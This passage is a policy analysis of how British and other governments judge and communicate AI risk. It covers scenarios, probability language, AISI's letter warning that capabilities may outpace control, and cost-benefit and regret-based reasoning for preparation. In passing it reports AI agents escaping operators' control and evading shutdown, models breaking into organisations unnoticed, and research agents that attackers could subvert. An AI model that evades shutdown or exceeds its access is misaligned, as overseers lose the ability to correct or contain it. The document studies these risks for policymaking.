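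The UK government has acted on part of this. For the 2023 edition it extended the window for non-malicious risks to five years, looked at more variations of each scenario and took chronic risks out of the matrix. It also published more of its reasoning. In July 2024 it set up a single ministerial committee on resilience, according to its response to the inquiry, and a year later it published the first analysis of chronic risks.

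The reforms help with slow pressures and familiar emergencies, but neither document yet covers sudden harm from a fast-changing technology. A five-year window is also long for AI. Even if METR's time horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow nearly 400-fold in that period. A likelihood score that was right in the first year could be badly wrong by the third.

### Can scenarios set priorities?

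Scenarios avoid the problem of scoring by leaving out probabilities. The Government Office for Science puts the likelihood of its scenarios "outside the scope" of its report. But a minister with £100 million to spend needs to know whether to worry more about the *Slow Burn* scenario or *Take-Off*. The GAO, which audits the US federal government for Congress, found a similar problem when it reviewed agencies' assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure. None had measured risk by combining likelihood and harm, so no agency had fully matched its safeguards to its risks.

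The office defends its scenarios as a way to test plans, not to rank dangers. Officials take a policy, ask how it would work in each of the five futures, and look for actions that help in several of them. Being able to run on paper for a week, for example, would help a hospital in all five, so its managers can prepare for that without knowing how likely each scenario is. The defence is good for measures like this, but others help much more in some scenarios than in others. A national plan for shutting down rogue AI agents would help a lot in *Open Frontier*, where some systems escape their operators' control and evade shutdown, and much less in *Augmented Growth*, where AI generally behaves as intended. Anyone deciding whether to fund that plan needs some view of how likely a loss of control is.

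People who use scenarios tend to make such judgements anyway. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and used only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. It chose them as the most relevant for testing its policies, and they probably are the most demanding. But it left out the two scenarios in which AI progress slows, where a plan to treat more patients with fewer staff could fail badly. If the department thought a slowdown was unlikely, it would have done better to say so and give a rough probability that others could challenge.

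The office also overstates its case when it writes that uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data". Data can reduce uncertainty, and the office itself dropped *AI Disappoints* because of three years of evidence. It advises departments to work out what they would need to measure to know which future is approaching. With those measurements, departments can use scenarios to set priorities even without precise odds. For example, *Take-Off* depends on AI automating its own development, so if METR finds another year of acceleration like the one at Anthropic, departments should spend more on preparing for that scenario.

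## What governments have said, and on what evidence

Departments that want to know which scenario is approaching depend heavily on what other officials tell them about AI. Some of those statements are based on thousands of test runs and others on little more than opinion, but ministers tend to present both in the same tone. The table sorts British examples by the evidence behind them and by what would show they are wrong.

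| Kind of claim | British example | Evidence | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Leading models succeed at about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks (December 2025) | AISI's tests | A careful repeat with a different result |
| Extrapolation | The length of some cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles about every eight months (December 2025) | A curve fitted to past models | New models well off the curve |
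| Possibility | Nobody can rule out an existential threat from future AI (October 2023) | Expert opinion, and no proof of safety | Evidence strong enough to rule it out |
| Likelihood | Such a threat is "highly unlikely" (October 2023) | Expert judgement | A poor record on many similar judgements |
| Nothing firm can be said | AI's course is uncertain (March 2026) | Disagreement among experts | Forecasts that keep proving accurate |

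Measured results are the easiest to check, but they depend on the test conditions. AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power in a test changes both their measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to be moving. A minister who quotes a success rate should therefore say how much computing power the models could use.

Other researchers can also challenge a measurement. In its December 2025 press release, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology claimed that AI was helping non-experts "succeed at lab work" that they could not have done before. The randomised trial in Massachusetts, published in 2026, found no clear benefit for novices across its three core tasks. It was too small to refute the claim, but ministers who repeat the claim should now mention the trial.

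AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time replaced the eight-month extrapolation after about three months. In April, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models could do work that used to require rare expertise. Quinn, a journalist at the news site Digit, reported the ministers' figure as a doubling every four months. That rate gives eightfold growth in a year, compared with 5.9-fold at 4.7 months. The four-month rate was slightly too fast for the February data, though the models AISI tested that spring were ahead of the trend.

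A bigger problem is that the ministers described what was doubling too broadly. In December the department said it was the length of "some cyber tasks". By April, in Quinn's account, AI's cyber capabilities in general were doubling. The December claim can be checked with enough tasks, but the April claim can't be, because nobody has a scale for measuring cyber capabilities in general.

Claims that something could happen are almost impossible to refute. If an official warns that AI "could" cause a disaster and none happens, the warning can still have been correct. A claim that nothing firm can be known is easier to refute. When Narayan wrote of "uncertain trajectories" in March 2026, he was right about 2030 but overstated the uncertainty about the next six months, for which the main extrapolations differed only by a factor of about two.

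### From "highly unlikely" to "already regulated"

Just before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the UK government published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI. City AM's *No10* reports that the paper found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat to humanity from future AI that was misused, badly controlled or misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Experts in the Government Office for Science nevertheless thought such a threat highly unlikely, because an AI system would have to outpace the measures against it and avoid being switched off.

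The two statements are compatible, since people often can't rule out things they consider very unlikely. But readers can choose the one they prefer. City AM put the first in its headline, and a minister who wanted to calm people could have quoted the second.

The two conditions are more useful than either statement, because later evidence can raise or lower the probability of each. Suppose, using invented figures, that in 2023 an official gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would outpace the measures against it, a 10 per cent chance that it would then avoid being switched off, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then be in danger. The overall probability would be 1 in 1,000 (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20). If new evidence raised the 5 per cent to 30 per cent, the overall probability would be 6 in 1,000. The official could truthfully call the outcome highly unlikely in both cases, although it had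 become six times as likely.

Ministers sounded more cheerful in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised an era of prosperity. He also said that progress showed no sign of slowing, that innovation was unpredictable, and that the newly renamed Institute wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. Those statements are hard to square with dismissing the pessimists, so his disagreement with them seems to have been mostly about tone.

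By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had joined the pressure group Control AI's campaign for stricter rules. The campaign warned that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons. The science department said that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep up with technical advances, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

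The government's claim that its framework would keep pace with AI amounted to a forecast, because it depended on how fast AI would improve. Narayan's answers that winter were more cautious. He wrote that many experts took loss of control seriously and that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress. If the government could not say how fast AI would improve, it had no good basis for claiming that its framework would keep pace.

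### The letter to the Prime Minister

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is the most important British statement so far. The four-page letter is from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and is dated 29 November 2026. Downing Street published it the next day, when Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister.

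The directors' main conclusion, quoted in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, was that AI might improve faster than people's means of controlling it if development continued as it was going, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They added that safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

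According to a fuller summary in Inc. Russia, De Zoete and Burnikell drew on three years of AISI's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. They thought that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027, partly because of the companies' figures on how much research their agents do.

At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents its researchers used in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares. Including shares would lower that ratio. For example, if a researcher earns £200,000 in salary and £600,000 in shares, £400,000 of agent use would be twice the salary but half the total pay. OpenAI may also pay less to run the agents than it charges customers. Spending on agents shows how much companies use them, but is little evidence of how much faster the models are improving.

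The directors also described a danger that does not depend on full automation. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems for some of the checking. Mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This seems the most convincing part of the argument because the pressure already exists. By June 2026, Anthropic's staff could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

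De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged weaknesses in their case, according to Inc. Russia. They presented their conclusion as a conjecture and did not know when AI progress would accelerate or by how much. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model, and many of the statistics were developers' own estimates. In a primer published with the letter, the AI Security Institute noted that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

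The evidence that AI progress is speeding up is stronger than the evidence that control will fall behind. METR's assessment of Anthropic provides some outside support for an acceleration. To show that capabilities will outpace oversight, AISI would also need to know how fast oversight is improving, and it has no measure of that comparable to the time horizon. Its published figures can even be read as showing the opposite. The effort needed to get past certain protections rose 40-fold in the six months between two models, while the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete grows only about 2.4-fold in six months at the February rate.

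Those two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that safety is ahead. An attacker needs only one way past a safeguard, and a very weak safeguard may still be weak after a 40-fold improvement. The numbers do show why the directors had to rely on judgement. Saying there is "no reliable evidence" that safety techniques will be adequate is a weaker claim than saying there is evidence they will fail, but it is still worrying.

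The directors' conclusion bears on one of the two conditions in the 2023 paper, that AI would have to outpace the measures against it. Anyone who accepted that paper's reasoning and finds the letter credible should consider an existential threat more likely than before, though possibly still improbable. Evidence on the other condition is more reassuring so far, because AISI's staff stopped all of their misbehaving agents within an hour of the alert that summer.

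### How the claim grew

Burnham read the directors' conclusion to the committee with its caveat, and told MPs he did not wish to be alarmist. But he went further in his own words. 10 Downing Street quoted him as saying that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as telling the committee, "We're at the tipping point". Within a single day, he had gone from reporting a possibility about which AISI was highly uncertain to saying that the world had reached it.

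A tipping point usually means a level past which change continues by itself. For AI research, that would be self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues did not think had begun. Burnham may only have meant that the situation was serious and that governments had little time, which he could have said without implying that anyone knew where the threshold was.

Politics probably explains some of the change in tone since 2025. Shortly before Burnham took office in July, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that he and his team did not regard AI as a priority in itself. By late November he had received AISI's letter, and a cyber-attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of the news site UnHerd, who thought it took both the letter and the attack to get Burnham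 "truly exercised". A Prime Minister can be right to change his mind after such events, but the strength of his language is then a poor guide to how much the underlying evidence has changed.

### "Much faster than anyone expected"

In its account of Burnham's evidence, 10 Downing Street also stated that frontier AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". This is false, because *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on two measures. It predicted that AI would improve about twice as fast as it did at fixing software bugs in mid-2025, and that it would reliably complete four-hour tasks a few months sooner than it did.

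Downing Street's claim would be fair if it said "most people" instead of "anyone". The typical forecaster in the 2022 tournament expected AI to win gold at the mathematics olympiad years later than it did. AISI underestimated the pace in its own cyber tests in November 2025. Sunak recalled that in 2023 even the heads of the leading companies said progress had surprised them.

The exaggeration matters because "anyone" suggests that nobody could have warned the government. Some people did, and at least one group expected AI to advance a little faster than it has. If the government made a mistake, it was giving those forecasts too little weight. Assuming that the most alarming forecasters will always be right would be just as unwise, since the same scenario's forecast for the software test was wrong.

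### Saying how likely and how sure

Officials in other fields have had to make vague words precise. British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick", which gives each phrase a fixed range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has a similar scale.

| Intelligence yardstick | Chance | Climate panel | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
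| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely | Up to 1% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | Up to 10% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | Up to 33% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | At least 66% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | At least 90% |
| Almost certain | At least 95% | Virtually certain | At least 99% |

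In 2023 officials called an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely", which on the intelligence yardstick means a 10 to 20 per cent chance. They can hardly have meant that, because a one-in-ten chance of human extinction would have dominated the summit. The tournament experts' median of 3 per cent counts as a "remote chance" on the same scale. A reader in 2023 could not tell whether the officials meant 10 per cent, 1 per cent or one in a million.

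The climate panel also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how far to trust the finding, given the quality and consistency of the evidence. A river engineer with a century of records might say with high confidence that a flood is unlikely next year. An engineer in the next valley, with three years of records, might give the same probability with low confidence. The second engineer's town should probably pay for better records before deciding how high to build its flood wall.

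De Zoete and Burnikell might have used "highly uncertain" to mean that the chance of capabilities outpacing control was close to 50 per cent. Or they might have had a much higher or lower figure in mind but thought the evidence too poor to defend it. Better evidence would help a lot in the second case and perhaps very little in the first.

An intelligence analyst might have rewritten their conclusion like this, with an invented probability, since AISI's was not in the sentence:

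> If companies keep automating AI research at the 2026 rate, there is a realistic possibility (40 to 50 per cent) that by the end of 2027 at least one of them will be using a model too capable for any cyber test it or AISI has. Our confidence is low because much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves and experts disagree about the pace.

This forecast is much narrower than the original, because a model can be too good for the available tests and still be under control. AISI would need several such forecasts to cover everything it meant by oversight, but somebody could check this one in January 2028. A single result wouldn't prove the probability wrong. If AISI published twenty forecasts at around 45 per cent, though, about nine should come true, and it would show that AISI's judgement was off if only two did, or if eighteen did.

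The climate panel normally states a likelihood only when its confidence is high. Under that rule the directors would have given no number, only a statement such as "capabilities may outpace oversight (low confidence)". The rule is sensible for scientists who publish a major assessment every several years, but a Prime Minister has to decide what to do before the evidence is good, so the form used in intelligence assessments would be more useful to him.

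If the letter had included a number, newspapers would have reported a 45 per cent chance of AI escaping human control, whatever the sentence actually covered, and would probably have left out the warning about low confidence. But omitting the number did not prevent exaggeration, as the tipping point shows.

### The United States, the EU and China

In September 2026 Donald Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". WSOC-TV reports that he has made winning the AI race against China a top priority for national and economic security and has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The post contains little argument, but a serious argument can be made for his position.

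International limits work only if countries can check that others are following them, and inspecting the software running in a data centre is harder than counting missiles. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose its lead without making the world any safer. Anthropic gives a similar reason for dropping its promise to reduce its own models' risk regardless of what competitors do. AISI's directors also admit they are highly uncertain, so the United States would be giving up a definite advantage to guard against a danger that nobody can measure.

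This is a good argument against a one-sided slowdown and for insisting on verification. It is less convincing as an argument against every kind of guardrail. One of Burnham's four guardrails is telling governments about incidents quickly, which would reduce an American company's lead very little. The argument also assumes that whoever wins the race will control the resulting systems. If AISI is right that companies may be unable to control more capable systems, even a president strong enough to command the companies might not be able to control what they build.

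The American approach also requires the government to know a lot about the models. AISI's US federal counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but chose not to publish it. The administration may know more than its public statements suggest, but outsiders can't tell, and they can't check whether the framework is any good.

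In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition led by campaign groups told Senate leaders that nobody outside the companies knew enough, and that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do. The coalition wanted compulsory independent audits, so it had a reason to stress this ignorance. It also called the risks "substantial" and "plausibly existential", but it is difficult to see how it could judge their size if it knew so little.

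The EU has expressed its position more through rules than speeches. Its Code of Practice lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must always assess. It also leaves forecasting largely to the companies, which must predict when their models will reach the next risk tier. The companies have the best data for this, but they also have the most to lose from an alarming forecast.

China's official position on what might happen is closer to Britain's than talk of an AI race suggests. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, lists the danger that AI could acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. Like the British paper of 2023, it treats this as possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

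China, the EU and the United States all signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic" harm. Since then they have disagreed mainly over who should act and who would gain from a delay. A government can sincerely accept that a catastrophe is possible and still oppose every proposal to prevent one, because "possible" covers such a wide range of probabilities that accepting it doesn't commit a government to any particular action.

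### What officials cannot see

AISI can only test models it can access. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about the report in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also provide solutions. His reply did not address whether British testers had lost access.

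If reports are right that the White House had asked companies to hold back new models, the decision was not entirely Anthropic's. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to another Anthropic model, Fable. Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act. British officials therefore need the goodwill of both the companies and Washington, and either could withdraw it when a model was most worth testing.

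Internal use makes the delay longer. Inc. Russia reports the directors' concern that companies increasingly use their most powerful models for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. If AISI first saw a model four months after a company began using it, and task lengths were doubling every four months, its estimate of the task lengths frontier models can handle would be half the true figure. A model that is never released might never appear in its trends. This would matter most for automated research, because companies are likely to use such models for it.

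In a September letter published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah, who chairs its science committee, asked Narayan how confident he was in developers' testing before release and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Officials who depend on companies for information need to be able to question it, which is harder if the same people work for both government and the companies.

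AISI planned to publish draft standards within weeks of the letter, covering how companies monitor their leading models, manage risks and report on automated research. The standards would be voluntary, so a company with something to hide could decline to follow them. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, suggested in ITPro making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. That would entitle officials to information they would otherwise rely on companies to volunteer. But a company could respond by launching its products elsewhere first, and the condition would be hard to apply to a model used only inside a laboratory in California.

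Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that she loses sleep over how fast the technology moves compared with governments. Officials who speak before they have good evidence will sometimes be wrong, but if they wait for it they may speak too late. In the week of Burnham's warning, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyber-attacks. If 20 million adults each spent half an hour on this, that would total 10 million hours. The advice is still reasonable, because a second account helps in any bank failure, but people may ignore the next warning if they start to think ministers worry too easily.

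Reassurance can do just as much harm. A hospital manager who heard in December 2025 that the existing framework could keep pace with AI had less reason to replace old equipment quickly. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government promised to review whether its new cyber-security rules should also cover government services, so it evidently no longer assumed the planned protections were broad enough.

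Vague language protects officials from blame, because a minister who says a disaster "could" happen isn't proved wrong whether it happens or not. If he said 20 per cent, MPs could later hold the figure against him, especially if he gave such figures regularly. That would be uncomfortable for him, but Parliament would begin to learn how far to trust his department's judgement about AI.

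## Reasons to prepare without agreed probabilities

A minister who published probabilities would still have to act before everyone agreed with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open which mistake is worse. Four arguments address that question without relying on an agreed probability of disaster.

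### Small chances of very large losses

The simplest argument for preparing starts from the premise that a few possible outcomes of AI would do far more damage than the ordinary ones. The average loss is the sum of each outcome's damage multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely disaster can account for most of it. If it does, a measure that makes the disaster slightly less likely can be worth a great deal.

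The British government's impact assessment for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (DSIT, 2025) cites a KPMG estimate that significant cyber-attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of GDP. A disaster that destroyed half a year's GDP would have the same average annual cost if it had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year.

If a small chance of a huge disaster is enough to justify a policy, anyone can justify any policy by inventing a large enough disaster. Opponents of regulation can use the same argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably raise the risk of extinction, and even a small chance that they are right would count heavily against restrictions.

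Governments can calculate how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 Budget gave AISI an extra £120 million. If a disaster would cost half a year's GDP, about £1.5 trillion, that money is well spent if it lowers the chance of a disaster by about 1 in 12,000. People who disagree about the total risk can still discuss whether better testing would reduce it by that much.

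### Weak and strong precaution

The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The reasoning is that proof may come only after the damage, so a government that insists on proof will sometimes act too late.

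Critics complain that weak precaution commits nobody to anything, since people can always disagree about what is cost-effective. But it does rule out the bad argument that incomplete evidence is reason enough not to act. Narayan promised to legislate only on evidence of serious gaps. Under weak precaution, incomplete evidence of a gap could still justify a law if the law's burden were small compared with the possible harm.

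The strong form of the precautionary principle bans an activity until its promoters show it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this would rule out every option, including doing nothing, because delay is also dangerous. For example, on 22 October 2026, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Models that can find such flaws are dangerous, but without them criminals might have found the flaws first. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two government pilots had already helped to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. A ban on AI not yet shown to be safe would have stopped that work too.

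Strong precaution is easier to defend for a narrow set of actions that would be hard to undo and offer little benefit. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) was written by someone who works at OpenAI and thinks fear of recursive self-improvement is producing bad policy, yet it supports laws to stop companies from letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. Lawmakers would still have to define how much oversight is enough, which is difficult when agents take over the work gradually.

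### Keeping options open

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. If evidence about the model's dangers is likely to improve, waiting lets the developer use that evidence to decide whether to release. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even when releasing now would be better than never releasing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10, but the model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous and causing damage of 100. Testing for a year would reduce the benefit to 8.

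- Release now: 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5
- Test for a year and release only if the model is safe: 0.95 × 8 = 7.6

Waiting is better than releasing now by 2.6 if the tests would catch any danger. If they would catch it only half the time, the expected value of waiting falls to 5.3 (0.95 × 8 − 0.025 × 92), barely more than that of releasing now.

Rules can be hard to reverse too. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Governments can reduce this risk by choosing measures that are easy to end, such as a testing programme or a law with an expiry date. Delaying a useful medicine by a year can also cause deaths, and governments should count such harm when they decide whether to wait.

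Governments also need to prepare some options in advance. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Each country first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to respect a limit, race openly or cheat in secret. A country that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying, so restraint may fail even if both sides want it. RAND therefore recommends audits, incident reporting and registers of computing facilities, which would keep an agreement possible.

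In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make the related argument that the American government should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy doesn't depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down.

### Doing tolerably well in every future

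In robust decision making, analysts who can't agree on probabilities test each policy in many simulated futures. They look for policies that do tolerably well in all of them, and for the conditions that make a policy fail. RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* tests 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation this way, across thousands of futures. Its economic model separates automation that replaces workers from automation that improves processes machines already carry out.

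This small example uses invented figures to show how such a choice can work. "Prepare" means measures such as testing, incident reporting and better backups, and "restrict" means limits on developing more capable AI. The first three columns of figures are losses.

| Invented losses | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
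| Prepare | 5 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Restrict | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between the loss a government suffers and the smallest loss it could have had in the same future. If progress accelerates, restricting would have limited the loss to 20, so a government that waited has a regret of 80. Under the minimax regret rule, a government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is preparing.

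Probabilities needn't be precise to be useful here. Suppose progress can only stall or accelerate, and p is the chance that it accelerates. The average losses are:

- Wait: 100p
- Prepare: 5(1 − p) + 40p = 5 + 35p
- Restrict: 30(1 − p) + 20p = 30 − 10p

Preparing is better than waiting if the probability of acceleration, p, is above about 8 per cent, and better than restricting if p is below about 56 per cent. Two ministers could therefore both support preparing even if one thought acceleration seven times as likely as the other did.

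Now suppose that preparing works less well than officials hope, and reduces the loss from acceleration to 70 instead of 40. The largest regret from preparing rises to 50, so the rule favours restriction. Only the estimate of how well the preparations work has changed, so a government using this rule still has to judge its own safeguards, even if it never agrees on the probability of acceleration. A risk model should supply that kind of estimate. In the hospital example, the equivalent is the chance that the backups fail once an intruder is inside.

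Minimax regret has an odder weakness, which is that an official could change the recommendation just by adding an option that everyone rejects. For example, the official could add a total ban to the original table, with losses of 60, 60 and 0. The ban's largest regret is 60, so nobody would choose it. But it reduces the smallest possible loss under acceleration to zero, which raises the largest regret of preparing to 40. The recommendation then becomes restriction, whose largest regret is still 30.

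The result also depends on how large a loss the government considers tolerable. If the limit is 40, preparing and restricting both pass in all three futures, but if it is 35, preparing fails. These weaknesses are good reasons to try several rules and sets of figures. If preparing comes out best in nearly all of them, the case for it is strong, and if it doesn't, officials know which figure to investigate.

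### What Britain is paying for

10 Downing Street says the Budget includes £500 million of new money for AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Businesses bear most of the cost of some other measures, and the rest have no published price.

| Measure | Known cost | If progress stalls | If it continues or accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
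| More testing by AISI | £120 million extra | Finds weaknesses in existing models | More useful, if companies give access in time |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Should help with natural outbreaks | Should also help with AI-assisted attacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Handles incidents like those of 2026 | More useful, if it can keep up |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | About £138 million a year for business | Helps against ordinary cyber-attacks | More useful as attacks grow |
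| Manchester Compact | Not stated | Incident reports and outside checks still help | Human control matters most and is hardest to check |

The case for the spending holds even if AI progress doesn't accelerate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argues that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and public services can withstand the threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £154 million for cyber defences. Preventing about 1 per cent of one year's business losses from cyber attacks would cover that, based on KPMG's estimate, which leaves out attacks on public services. The £40 million unit will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, and existing models have already caused several such incidents.

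Some of the money will make Britain more dependent on the companies it is trying to check. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the biosecurity initiative also gets up to £200 million in credits and access to AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. techUK represents the technology industry and had asked for more funding for AISI, so its approval of the package is unsurprising.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

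The bill, which had reached its final exchanges between the two Houses of Parliament by late November, has much more detailed costings. It would extend existing cyber-security rules to about 860 more firms. Most are managed service providers, which run IT for other organisations, and the rest are data centres and companies that remotely control large amounts of electrical equipment. The costed measures would come to about £1.2 billion over ten years. RPC's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, an opinion from the committee that checks such costings, puts the net cost to business at £137.7 million a year and rates the analysis fit for purpose.

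DSIT, the science department, could not put a value on the bill's benefits, so it calculated how many attacks the bill would have to prevent to cover its costs. For managed service providers and data centres, the bill would have to prevent 109 attacks a year, assuming each costs £1.1 million. That is about one attack for every eight firms. In a government survey, 74 per cent of large businesses reported a breach or attack within a year, and about one in five affected businesses of all sizes suffered a bad outcome, such as losing money or data. If these providers and data centres are similar, about 126 of them would suffer a bad outcome each year, and the bill would have to prevent 86 per cent of those outcomes. Some firms suffer several attacks, which would make the target easier to reach, but the bill still looks unlikely to pay for itself through the firms' own savings.

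Most of the benefit probably goes to other people. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which provides laboratory testing for London hospitals. Hospitals postponed over 11,000 appointments and procedures, and Synnovis lost an estimated £32.7 million, 30 times the figure DSIT used for an attack. Preventing four losses of that size a year would cover the new costs of managed service providers and data centres, even without counting the harm to patients. The argument from rare, large losses works well here because such attacks have happened and people can check the figures.

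DSIT also assumed that attacks would not become more common or more expensive. If AI doubled the cost of an attack, the bill would have to prevent only about 55 a year. The bill would therefore be a much better investment if AI kept improving than if progress stalled. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the government later proposed 64 amendments, so the bill's costs may have changed too.

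### Incident reporting

Organisations covered by the current rules reported only 22 incidents in 2021, largely because the rules define a reportable incident so narrowly. The bill widens that definition. *Incident reporting*, a government factsheet, explains that an organisation would have to send a short notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident, and a fuller report after 72 hours. DSIT puts the cost at £201 million over ten years. It expects reporting to prevent few incidents in the first year but to speed up recovery, and to improve defences later as regulators learn from the reports.

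The words "becoming aware" matter a lot for AI agents because an organisation may not notice that an agent has broken in. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed its models' break-ins, and OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare intrusion at least 29 days after recording it. A British hospital in the agency's position would have had nothing to report until OpenAI contacted it. Requiring developers to report incidents would fill this gap. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an October amendment meant to help the government learn how AI incidents happen. Detailed rules will follow after consultation, so it is too early to tell whether developers will have to report.

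Reporting by developers also addresses the evidence dilemma more directly than any other measure here. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sets out points of agreement among researchers from many countries, argues that governments can greatly help research by setting up such reporting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. If a government waits for better evidence without requiring anyone to provide it, the harm may happen before the evidence arrives.

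### The Manchester Compact and American proposals

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

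Openness and outside checks would be useful at any pace of progress. The ability to step in matters far more if progress accelerates, but governments can't secure it just by signing an agreement, because it depends on control methods that may not work on more capable systems. The guardrail on public confidence is too vague for anyone to check. RAND's model suggests the agreement would depend on whichever rival found transparency most burdensome. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could reduce that burden a little.

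In a RAND paper of October 2026, Sarma and colleagues propose policy options that they say perform well across a range of plausible trajectories for AI. They identify two existing problems that would matter in any of them. The first is that nobody systematically reports how much AI research AI systems do, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement comes from AI's own ideas. The second is that research agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took over one agent could subtly influence future AI systems. Better reporting and tighter security would help even if AI stopped improving, though companies would bear the cost and might have to share some secrets.

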